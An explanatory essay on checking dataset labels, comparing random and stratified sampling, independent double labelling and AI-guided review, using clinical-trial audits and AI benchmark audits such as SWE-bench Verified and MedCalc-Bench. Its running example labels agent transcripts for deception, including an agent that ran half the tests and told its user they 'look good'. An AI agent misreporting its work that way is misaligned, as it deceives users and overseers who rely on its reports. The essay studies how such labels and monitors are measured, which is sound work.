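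*Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar contrast for an ovarian cancer drug. Checking the data against hospital records left the hazard ratio for progression or death at 0.57. When independent radiologists reread the scans, the hazard ratio was 0.64, although this analysis left out the few patients without a scan to review. The drug still appeared to work, but the estimated benefit was smaller.

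The laboratory's transcripts record whether a test passed, much as a date of death is recorded, but deciding whether the agent deceived its user takes judgement, as assessing tumour response does. The reassuring results for recorded facts may therefore not apply to deception labels.

A sample could still show the laboratory that its judgements are unreliable. If someone had reclassified a random 10% of those 460 cancer scans and disagreed as often as the monitors did, they would have found about six disagreements, which would have been a good reason to check more. The ICON6 team checked how accurately staff had copied the less critical data from paper forms for 25 of the 486 patients. They had decided in advance to check everyone if more than 0.5% of the entries were wrong. The error rate was 0.18%, so they did not check the rest.

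### Continuous quality control

Sampling can prevent errors if it begins while people are still collecting the data. ACT NOW, a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal, used it this way at 30 US sites where staff were abstracting medical records. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, describe the procedure:

1. Each site paused after its first three cases, and again after every 25.
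2. A second person abstracted the first three cases, and later one randomly chosen case per round, without seeing the original entries.
3. Software listed every discrepancy between the two versions.
4. Both abstractors met the study's coordinators and consulted the medical record to settle each discrepancy.
5. The site corrected its errors and received a plan for avoiding them in future.

A site passed if its error rate was 4.93% or lower. If it failed, it had to repeat the check on three more cases. After a second failure, its staff had to retrain and pass another check before they could continue. Twelve of the 30 sites had to repeat at least one check. A typical round took one extra abstraction and a one-hour meeting, plus some preparation and follow-up.

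The software found 2,394 discrepancies across 215 checked cases. Only 573 were true errors, in which the first abstractor's entry did not match the medical record. That entry was correct in the other 1,821, so counting every discrepancy as an error would have made the error rate about four times too high. But the comparison could not reveal errors that both abstractors had made.

The error rate also depends on which fields are counted. The 573 errors were 1.2% of all 48,880 fields but 3.0% of the 18,843 fields that contained an entry. Many fields are blank because they don't apply to the patient, and these are usually easier to get right. A laboratory that extracts dozens of facts from each transcript could likewise make its error rate look lower by counting blank fields.

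The error rate among filled fields fell by about half a percentage point with each round (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.88 points). Garza and colleagues do not claim that the checks caused the fall. The study had no comparison group, and staff may have improved with practice. Only sites with many cases reached the later rounds, so differences between large and small sites could also explain part of it.

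### How strict the stopping rule should be

The PRECISE trial, which tested the drug pregabalin for sciatica, had a looser rule. For most outcomes collected by telephone, Mathieson, Billot and colleagues (2016) planned to compare a random 10% of participants' paper files with the database. If the error rate was above 10%, they would draw another 10% sample and lower the limit to 9%. They would keep drawing samples, lowering the limit by one percentage point each time, until one passed. Staff would enter the two most important outcomes twice.

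Lowering the limit makes it harder for poor data to pass by luck in a later sample. The team also planned to investigate and correct every inconsistency it found. But the first limit is about twice as high as ACT NOW's, and the rule does not require staff to retrain. The check also starts from the paper file, so it can find copying mistakes but not answers that staff recorded wrongly during the call.

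The choice of limit greatly affects how often a flawed dataset passes. Suppose the laboratory has 97 wrong labels among its 1,000 transcripts and reviewers who make no mistakes. With a random sample of 100 and a limit of 10%, the dataset would pass on the first attempt 63% of the time, with at least 87 wrong labels remaining. With ACT NOW's limit of 4.93%, it would pass about 2% of the time.

### An audit of an AI benchmark

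The audit of *MIRROR* shows how sampling can work for an AI benchmark. One researcher checked 420 items, divided by experiment, and found a single genuine label error. The researcher checked all 220 items from one experiment because it had produced extreme differences between models. The other 200 came from random samples of 25 or 50 items in each of five more experiments. Software had failed to extract a response properly in 40 cases, 35 of them in the fully checked experiment and the other five in just one of the sampled experiments.

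The researcher agreed with the automated labels on 89.8% of the checked items. More than half of those items came from one experiment, where agreement was only 84.1%, so the overall figure does not estimate agreement across the whole benchmark. The smaller samples also leave considerable uncertainty. In an experiment where the researcher checked 25 items and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%.

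The researcher's own labels could also be disputed. In a separate check, five people labeled 600 items, and all five gave the same label to 85.5% of them. According to the documentation for *MIRROR*, model-based checks of the answers to its 597 two-part tasks were incomplete when the researcher submitted the paper, so some of those answers may be wrong.

### Faults confined to one category

The main objection to sampling is that a small sample can miss a fault that affects only one kind of item. Suppose 30 of the laboratory's 1,000 transcripts show agents using a particular database program. The extraction model often misreads this program's logs, so 15 of the 30 transcripts have the wrong label.

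A random sample of 100 would include about three of the 30 transcripts. It would have a 20% chance of containing none of the 15 wrong labels, and a 55% chance of containing at most one. A single error would give the laboratory little reason to suspect a pattern. The fault adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, but it makes the labels useless for studying how agents behave with that program.

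Supporters of sampling reply that the laboratory should use stratified sampling, dividing the transcripts into categories and drawing a random sample from each. If reviewers read ten of the 30 database transcripts, the chance of seeing no wrong labels would be about 1 in 10,000. That would leave 90 readings for the other 970 transcripts.

To estimate the overall error rate from a stratified sample, the laboratory has to weight each category by its size:

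overall error rate = (N₁/N) × e₁ + (N₂/N) × e₂ + …

Here N is the total number of transcripts, N₁ is the number in the first category, and e₁ is the error rate reviewers found in it. Suppose reviewers find five wrong labels among the ten database transcripts and nine among the other 90. The weighted estimate of the error rate is 0.03 × 50% + 0.97 × 10%, or 11.2%, whereas dividing 14 by 100 would give 14%.

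Stratified sampling works best when the laboratory has chosen the right categories. If it had grouped the transcripts by length, the database transcripts might have been spread across every group. Having more categories makes it more likely that one will isolate the fault, but leaves fewer readings for each. With 20 categories and 100 readings, reviewers would read five transcripts per category. Even if all five labels were correct, the error rate in that category could be as high as 45%.

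Statistics on the whole dataset can help the laboratory choose its categories. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a stroke trial in which one site had fabricated data on 438 patients. Central monitoring detected the fraud after on-site monitoring had missed it. The laboratory could similarly compare the share of "yes" labels across programs, task types and transcript lengths, then read more transcripts wherever the share looked unusual. This would not reveal every fault. If the extraction model mistakenly changed as many "yes" labels to "no" as "no" labels to "yes", the share for the database program would look normal.

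## The case for independent checks of every label

Stratified sampling can miss a fault if no one thought to make a category for it. Supporters of independent labelling would instead have two parties label every transcript from the source, and a third person, the adjudicator, settle any differences. A person who read the database program's logs correctly would disagree with the model on all 15 mislabelled transcripts, even if no one had suspected that program. If labelling everything twice costs too much, supporters would do it for every transcript that could change a decision.

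Suppose a person labels all 1,000 transcripts without seeing the model's labels and gets 10% of them wrong. The model got 97 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 10 transcripts, so their labels agree and nobody notices the error. They differ on about 178, and an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time leaves about nine of those wrong. The dataset ends up with about 19 wrong labels, compared with 47 when reviewers saw every proposed label and corrected those they thought were wrong.

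Part of that gain comes from assuming that someone labelling from scratch catches 90% of the model's errors, while a reviewer who sees the proposed label catches 70%. Reviewers do tend to defer to AI suggestions, though how much varies. The rest of the gain comes from the adjudicator, who overrules most of the mistakes made by the person labelling from scratch.

### Double data entry

Clinical researchers have long used this method for copying. In double data entry, two people independently type the same forms into a database and a third resolves the differences. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected 93 papers published from 1978 to 2008 that reported how accurate a clinical dataset was. After removing outliers, they pooled the error rates for four methods:

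| Method | What happens | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | Staff find facts in patients' records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Optical scanning | Software reads paper forms | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Single data entry | One person types in a form | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Double data entry | Two people type in a form and a third settles differences | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

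Only the last two rows compare one person with two on the same kind of task, and there the error rate halves. The gap between 6.57% and 0.14% does not measure the benefit of adding a second person, because the tasks also differ. Data entry is simpler than abstraction, since staff only copy an answer that someone has already written in a box.

Even that comparison is weak, because most of the papers reported a single study's error rate with nothing to compare it to, and teams that pay for double entry may be more careful in other ways. Garza and colleagues also note that different rules for counting errors and fields can change a rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the difference between single and double entry.

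Studies that compared several methods on the same material found larger benefits. In *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms Processing*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) processed questionnaires from 200 hip-replacement patients in three ways. Across 21,608 tick-box fields, single entry produced eight errors, while double entry and optical scanning produced one each. The researchers consulted the original form only where the methods disagreed, so a mistake made by all three would have counted as correct.

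Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011), in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, randomly assigned participants to check data visually, by reading it aloud, or by double entry, which means typing everything in again. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the dataset as double entry. Reading aloud also removed significantly more errors than visual checking, without any retyping, so some of the benefit of double entry may come from making people attend to every item.

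### Why the second label must come from the source

Two people who copy the same form accurately will agree even if the form is wrong. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, show how much an audit can miss when it checks a database only against the form. Published audits found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields when they compared databases with the study's forms, and an average of 976 when they compared them with the original source, such as the medical record.

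The two averages come from different studies, and the second comes mainly from patient registries, so the gap partly reflects differences between the datasets. But the researchers also had two trials with double-entered data that auditors had checked against both the forms and the source. In the first trial, the error rate was 0 per 10,000 fields against the forms and 8.3 against the source. In the second, the rates were 3.7 and 15.4.

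These rates were low because staff at the drug-treatment clinics usually recorded trial data on structured worksheets, which served as the source. In an epilepsy trial, where staff abstracted data from complicated hospital records, Nahm and colleagues found 139 errors in 3,250 fields, or 428 per 10,000. That audit covered only five patients.

The laboratory could make the same mistake by giving its second labeller the model's list of extracted facts to save time. The extraction step makes an error in 5% of transcripts, or about 50, and in those both labellers would start from the same wrong facts and could agree on the wrong answer. To catch these errors, the second labeller has to read the transcript instead of relying on the list.

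### Doubling a harder task

Reading a source is harder than copying a form, and having two people do the work seems to help less. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had about 100 postgraduate students extract four numbers from each of 20 published medical trials. The numbers were the size of each treatment group and how many people in it had a particular side effect or complication. Then 43 pairs of students compared their answers and discussed the differences until they agreed.

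After the comparison, the share of drug trials in which the students had made at least one error fell from 65% to 45%, and the share of other trials fell from 60% to 40%. The comparison reduced wrong numbers but not mismatches. Zhu and colleagues suggest that students missed the mismatches because they checked the values and overlooked which group each belonged to. The pairs had no adjudicator, and more experienced students made fewer errors, so a professional team might do better.

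Zhu and colleagues summarise two earlier trials that compared independent double extraction with having a second person verify the first person's work. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) found error rates of 14.5% with double extraction and 17.7% with verification, and Li and colleagues (2018) found 15% and 16%. These results are the best evidence here for the laboratory's choice, because both methods used two people and started from the source. They suggest that labelling transcripts independently would improve on ordinary review, but by less than the fall from 47 wrong labels to 19.

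### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

Comparing two people's work doesn't reveal an error if both made the same mistake, but teams sometimes assume that no errors remain once every disagreement is resolved. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a study at four sites where staff entered about 5.5 million values twice. After supervisors resolved roughly 46,000 errors that the comparison exposed, the final error rate was reported as 0%, which leaves out any mistake that both people made in the same way.

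A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many such mistakes remain. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The laboratory can do something similar if two people label every transcript without seeing the model's label or each other's.

Suppose the adjudicator confirms that the first person's labels exposed 78 of the model's errors and the second person's exposed 68, with 55 errors in both groups. Together they found 91 different errors. The first person found 55 of the second person's 68, or 81%. If that person also found 81% of all the errors, the total must be about 78 ÷ 0.81, or 96, and about five remain. With n₁ and n₂ for the numbers each person found and m for the number both found, the formulas are:

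estimated total errors = n₁ × n₂ / m

estimated errors missed by both = (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

The model actually made 97 errors, so six remain. The estimate is close because the example assumes that one person's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it.

That assumption fails if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose 20 of the 97 involve lies that only a database specialist would recognise, and neither person is one. Of the other 77, one person might find 62 and the other 54, with 43 found by both. The formula again gives an estimate of about five remaining errors, but 24 remain. When people tend to miss the same errors, the laboratory should treat the estimate as a minimum.

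### The cost

At 20 minutes per transcript, the laboratory would need about 390 hours for a person to label every transcript once, including adjudication. Reading only the 103 flagged transcripts would take 34 hours. Capture-recapture needs a second person, which would nearly double the 390 hours.

The extra work may also make little difference to a study's findings. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports that double extraction in the Buscemi trial took 49 minutes longer on average and barely changed the pooled medical results. Similarly, in four trials of a drug for intestinal worms covered by *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, double entry removed errors but had a limited effect on the estimated infection rates and on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy.

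Supporters reply that a team cannot assume its errors are harmless. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, warn that one wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero or make a significant result non-significant. This is most likely when the dataset is small or the wrong value is extreme. A single wrong yes/no label among 1,000 could hardly have that effect, though it might matter in a category with only ten transcripts.

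A team can also limit double labelling to the data that matters most. In a pneumococcal vaccine trial in the Philippines, staff entered forms twice for children in the core trial and once for everyone else. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that the organisers reconsidered double entry after a year because the errors seemed very minor, but kept it after finding high error rates on some forms, including those for serious adverse events.

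If the laboratory needed the labels to decide whether to release one agent, and that agent had produced 200 of the transcripts, labelling those twice would take about 236 readings. The laboratory should choose which transcripts to recheck before seeing the results, because rechecking only the "yes" labels could never raise the measured deception rate.

### Transcripts with no single answer

Some transcripts have no clearly correct label, such as the one in which the agent ran half the tests and said they "look good". An adjudicator who has to choose "yes" or "no" will make the answer look more certain than it is. Adding more labellers would not produce a true answer.

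A reviewer who sees "yes" and finds it reasonable may accept it, but independent labels at least reveal that the case is disputed. The laboratory can then clarify its definition, remove the transcript or report results with and without it. In the ACT NOW study of newborns, coordinators rewrote the abstraction guidelines when repeat abstractions showed that ambiguous wording had caused errors.

*Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports an error rate at least four percentage points below the pooled rate of 6.57% for medical record abstraction. The study's staff abstracted some cases twice, but they also had special training, so the repeat abstraction may not explain the difference. They re-abstracted only about 200 of some 1,800 cases, which means a team can learn from disagreements without labelling everything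 twice.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is a harder case for supporters of independent checks because several people had checked each item and it still contained many faults. In the original SWE-bench, a model reads a description of a real software problem and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix is correct, so they serve as the reference label.

According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers separately rated how clear each description was and whether its tests would reject valid fixes. OpenAI discarded a problem if any one of the three reported a serious fault, rather than asking an adjudicator to settle differences. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI built the final set of 500 from the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI was confident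 that only 5% to 10% of the final set was flawed, partly because three people had assessed each problem.

OpenAI later re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious faults. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed. But the faulty problems number about 82, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500.

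In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. For example, the tests for one mathematics problem checked fixes for three separate issues, but the description covered only one. A model trained on the original fix could still pass, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

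Supporters of independent labelling reply that the 2024 reviewers rated existing tests by reading them, which is not an independent check. In an independent check, another engineer would have written a fix from only the description and the code, and the tests would then have been run on it. A working fix for the first problem with a differently named function would have failed immediately, exposing the fault. A fourth reviewer using the same rating scale might well have missed it, as the first three did.

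This reply is persuasive, although one extra solution would not expose every fault, since the engineer might happen to write what the tests required. The check would have been expensive but possible. The 2024 reviewers estimated that 455 of the 500 problems would each take a capable engineer an hour or less.

OpenAI's next audit made its reviewers more independent of the AI system that assisted them. In July 2026 the company examined SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged it from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the AI's analysis. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the engineers found 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while AI agents working with a researcher found 200. The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers reported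 this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. However, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the audit provides little evidence about faults in the other 445.

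## The case for letting AI pick the labels that people review

Labelling every transcript a second time would take the laboratory about 390 hours, and roughly nine in ten of those readings would confirm a label that was already correct. Supporters of AI-guided review would have a model check all 1,000 labels for likely errors and ask experts to read only the ones it flags. They argue that a model can read everything several times cheaply, while experts have limited time and should spend it on the labels most likely to change.

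In the earlier example, reviewers spent 34 hours on 103 flagged labels and removed a net 40 wrong ones, or more than one an hour. Independent labelling removed 78 but took five hours for each.

But experts can't correct a label they never see. The program in that example flagged 60% of the wrong labels, so 39 of the 97 would have remained even if the reviewers made no mistakes. To match independent labelling, which left 19, the program would have had to flag at least 80%. The case for AI-guided review depends on how many wrong labels such programs find in practice, and audits of published benchmarks give some evidence of this.

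### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues audited, tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. Doctors use such scores to help decide whom to admit to hospital or treat preventively. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools built the benchmark from published case reports. It covers 55 calculations and has 11,100 items, including 1,047 in the test set. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference label.

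GPT-3.5 matched each patient's note to a suitable calculation. GPT-4 then extracted the facts the calculation needed, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results, and a Python script turned those facts into a label. The builders also reviewed the test items by hand, but many errors remained. Ye and colleagues found three recurring types of error.

Some labels were wrong because GPT-4 misread the patient's note. It recorded one patient's haemoglobin level of 17.1 as the level of albumin, another blood protein, although no patient could have that much albumin. The script then produced a label of −2.75, but nobody could have calculated the correct value because the note didn't include an albumin level. Other labels were wrong because of errors in the scripts. The code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice.

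The remaining type was a question that no one could answer from the note. One item asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The label was 139.392, but the right response was that the correction did not apply.

### The audit, the recomputation and the physicians' review

Ye and colleagues started with an automated check and asked physicians to review labels only after it had found evidence of a problem. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, audit each existing label five times, using web search to find the correct formula, and flagged a label if at least four of the five audits found a problem with it. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 test labels (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculations. A physician checked seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the audit on all seven.

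The researchers then had the same model recompute every answer five times without the old label. It could search the web, run code and answer "unknown". They accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This gave 887 new labels, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, 66 recorded the model's conclusion that the note did not support an answer, and 601 agreed with the original. For the remaining 160 items, the runs differed too much to produce a new label.

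Three physicians worked out answers to 50 of the 286 disputed items, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases (74%) and the original in 10 (20%).

These two percentages describe only the most disputed labels. The researchers ranked the items by how far the two labels differed and picked the 50 from that list, so the 20% does not mean that four-fifths of MedCalc-Bench is wrong. The selection made good use of the physicians, because a random 50 would have contained only about 14 disputed labels.

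Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are likely to be wrong or impossible to compute. An earlier clinician review had recommended removing 10.3% of the test items. But the 27% counts discrepancies between the original and new labels, and the physicians sided with some of the originals. If a fifth of these 286 original labels were right, as in the physicians' sample, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The share of correct original labels could be higher or lower among the items the physicians did not see, where the two labels tended to be closer. The count also leaves out any errors among the 160 items without a new label.

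The audit also cannot show how many wrong labels the search missed, because no physician examined the 601 items on which both labels agreed. The audit and the recomputation flagged similar numbers of labels, but the same model did both.

The physicians' review shows why experts should make the final decision. The new label differed from the physician's answer in 13 of the 50 cases, so automatically replacing every disputed label would have introduced some new errors. The physicians' notes also showed that some questions had several defensible answers. Many patient histories covered weeks or months, but the question did not say which day the score was for. To convert high doses of the opioid methadone to their morphine equivalent, an older US guideline multiplies by 12, while the current one multiplies by 4.7.

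### Effects on scores and training

With the original labels, four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items. Ye and colleagues estimate that those labels understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. But physicians had checked at most 50 of the replacement labels, and Gemini had produced the rest, so part of that difference could come from the tested models making the same mistakes as Gemini. The 887 items also exclude those on which Gemini's runs did not agree, which are probably harder than average.

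The researchers also tested what happens when developers train on such labels. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on matching the label. One copy learned from the original labels and the other from Gemini's.

Both copies started with 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. By the end of training, the copy with the original labels reached 38.4% and the copy with the new ones 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. The reported 95% confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is probably too narrow for a test of only 50 questions. The two sets of labels also differed most on these questions, so the result exaggerates the effect on ordinary items. On all 887 items, graded against Gemini's labels, the gap was 8.7 points. On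 three other medical test sets, it averaged about one point.

MedCalc-Bench's maintainers have since released versions 1.1 and 1.2, beginning in November 2025. In December they started a separate "MedCalc-Bench-Verified", which they were still changing in January 2026. The release notes mention repaired calculators and replaced patient notes, but Ye and colleagues could not tell from them how the maintainers had checked the labels.

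The revisions make scores hard to compare. Anthropic published a MedCalc-Bench score of 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026 without naming the version. When Ye and colleagues ran the model, it scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2, which suggests that Anthropic had used the original. About 70% of the test items and their annotations had changed between versions, so corrected labels do not explain the whole 18-point difference.

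### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Gemini had to read each patient's note to find suspect labels. Another method uses only which models' answers matched the label. Examiners similarly suspect an answer key when the best students tend to be marked wrong on a question and weaker students marked right.

Sander Land and Daniel Bikel developed this into a ranking method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a set of statistical models, long used for school and university tests, that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. The method has five steps:

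1. Collect answers from many models. Land and Bikel used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Most items ask which of several responses is best, and the rest are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science.
2. Drop the items that cannot distinguish between models, mainly those on which every model gave the same answer. This left 19,164.
3. Estimate each model's ability, θ, from the items on which better models usually do better.
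4. For each item, fit a curve for the chance that a model of a given ability matches the label.
5. Fit the curve again under two opposite assumptions about very strong models: that they would always match the label, and that they would never match it. If "never" explains the answers better, flag the label.

The curve has the formula:

chance of matching the label = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

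Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The chance is close to c for very weak models and close to d for very strong ones. The last step compares the fit at d = 1 with the fit at d = 0, and the size of the difference determines the item's place in the review queue. One flagged item asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The label is 150, but the correct answer is 240.

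Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% had the wrong label, excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste. The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

Land and Bikel do not report flag recall, but it follows from these figures. The flagged group contains about 708 faulty items (81% of 874), and the other 18,290 contain about 549 (3%):

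flag recall = 708 / (708 + 549) ≈ 56%

Because the 3% is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 61%. This is close to the 60% assumed for the laboratory's program, but the method raised far fewer false alarms, flagging less than 1% of the sound items. At those rates, the laboratory's reviewers would read 63 labels instead of 103. The formula for flagged review gives 59 remaining wrong labels, compared with 57.

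All these percentages depend on another model's judgement. Land and Bikel considered it impractical for people to review some 20,000 items, so they had GPT-5.4 decide which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments on both sides. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, although removing it hardly changed the ranking. The researchers read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when neither response was clearly better. If it also missed errors that other models miss, the method's recall is below 56%.

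The dropped items leave another gap, especially for safety work. By Land and Bikel's counts for each part of the benchmarks, they dropped 933 of 4,091 safety items (23%), compared with about 5% of the others. On most of the dropped items, every model had matched the label. That often means the case was clear, but the models could also have agreed on a wrong answer, which this method would never reveal. By contrast, every model except the specialised reward models rejected the label on 27 items. The researchers read these items and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five debatable.

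The method flags some hard questions whose labels are correct. It flagged six of the 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that independent experts had validated. Weaker models seem to have guessed on these, while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. A wrong label would produce the same pattern of answers, so an expert has to decide whether the label is correct.

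A laboratory would also need many models to use this method. Of the top 100 labels, 98% were wrong with 114 models, 97% with 57, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. The method therefore suits an established benchmark better than a new set of transcripts that few models have labelled.

Reviewers can also use the suspect labels to look for models that may have learned the benchmark's mistakes, since such models would agree with those labels unusually often. One reward model, a type that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference questions, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its developers may have trained it on overlapping data, though Land and Bikel could not confirm this.

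### Simpler signals

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for questions that do not fit with the rest of a test. Researchers who summarise a benchmark by its average score treat it as measuring one ability. If it does, a model that answers one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly. Truong and colleagues check each question with three statistics: its average correlation with the other questions, the strength of those correlations compared with chance, and its correlation with the total score. A negative value suggests that the question is faulty.

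They applied the statistics to nine benchmarks and had experts inspect the questions ranked most suspicious. In the best case, 84% of the top 50 were flawed. But a sound question can also have a negative value if it tests a different skill from the rest. That could easily happen in the laboratory's dataset, where spotting a lie about a database may have little to do with spotting a lie about a test result.

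Truong and colleagues tested the three statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. None of the statistics found every flawed question on its own, and they tended to find different ones. The earlier review had used disagreement between models to choose which questions to inspect, so the 88 may leave out errors on which models agree. That would make any search based on models' answers look more complete than it is.

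Correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in the model ranking. The Stanford AI Lab reports that about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, nearly all because of grading faults, such as software that rejected "$4.00" because it expected "4". Given each question with its answer key and some sample responses, OpenAI's o1 model identified invalid questions with 98% precision. People who read only the questions and labels would have missed most of the grading faults.

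Experts were still necessary for ThaiExam, a benchmark made from Thai examinations. A native speaker who reviewed the flagged questions found some whose answers depended on Thai cultural norms rather than logic. Scanning software had also misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which changed the meaning of some questions.

Cruder flags can waste much more of an expert's time. The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues relied on a majority vote of ten models, and only 23.8% of the flags it checked were real errors. At that rate, an expert would read about four flagged questions to find one error. That is still fewer than the ten or so that random reading would take if about a tenth of the labels were wrong.

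The subject may explain part of the difference from Land and Bikel's results, because cybersecurity facts change and are hard to verify. Counting every model's vote equally explains another part. When Land and Bikel ranked their own items by simple disagreement, the share of wrong labels in the top 200 fell from 95% to 73.5%. Counting only the ten strongest models raised it to 91.5%.

### Inspecting the whole task

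Models' answers can show that something is wrong with an item, but not what. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that looks for the fault directly. One AI agent gathers a benchmark's files, and another reads the instructions, the software environment and the scoring code. For each problem it finds, the second agent cites the relevant file, rates the severity and suggests a repair, which gives a human reviewer something specific to check.

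The researchers ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics and 42.2% for safety and alignment, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned scoring, such as an unreliable LLM judge.

These are rates of flags, not all of which are correct. People reviewed 56 of the major findings from 12 widely used benchmarks and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. The system's accuracy may differ on safety tasks, where the right answer is often a matter of judgement, so the 42.2% is a reason to examine safety benchmarks closely, not an estimate of their error rate.

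Wang and colleagues also estimated recall by comparing the auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently proposed. The researchers broke these repairs down into 21 separate faults. The auditor found 14 (67%), or 17 if partial matches count. It also reported 11 problems in seven tasks that the maintainers had not proposed to repair, and reviewers confirmed eight. The maintainers' list was therefore incomplete, and the 67% does not account for faults that both they and the auditor missed.

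The auditor did better when it could also read recordings of agents attempting the tasks. It then noticed faults that appear only when the software runs. On average, it rated only 53% of the major faults it found this way as major when it read the task files alone. Reading the files alone did, however, expose some that the recordings did not.

Combining different searches could therefore bring the laboratory closer to the 80% recall it needs. If two searches each flagged 60% of the wrong labels and missed errors independently, together they would flag 84%. Reviewers would then need 57 hours to read about 170 transcripts. Two searches by similar models are unlikely to miss errors independently, so the gain would be smaller. The laboratory would do better to pair searches that use different evidence, such as one that reads the logs and another that compares models' answers.

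### Reviewing only the answers marked wrong

Many teams use an even simpler flag and review the questions that a strong model fails. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for four physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They took questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, and had a physicist from the relevant subfield review each one. In three of the benchmarks, which drew on public exercises and exam-style problems, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to the benchmark or its grader and the other four to the model. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution expressed the same quantity as (√6/18)P.

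Letting AI pick the labels that people review is very efficient, since reviewers found a fault almost every time they checked one. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers corrected the grading and removed flawed questions. The two scores cover different sets of questions, because only 116 of the original 202 remained.

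But reviewing only a model's failures favours that model. Experts can raise its score by correcting wrong labels among those failures, but they never review the wrong labels that match its mistakes. Suppose the laboratory's monitor is right about 90% of the transcripts, regardless of whether the label is correct. The 97 wrong labels make it appear to be right about 82%. If experts review the 178 transcripts on which the monitor and the label differ, and correct every wrong label they find, its measured accuracy becomes 91%, which is slightly too high because about ten wrong labels that match the monitor's errors remain. A monitor that tended to repeat the labelling model's mistakes would gain more. The laboratory can reduce this bias by letting models other than the monitor choose what to review, and by including some transcripts on which the monitor and the label agree.

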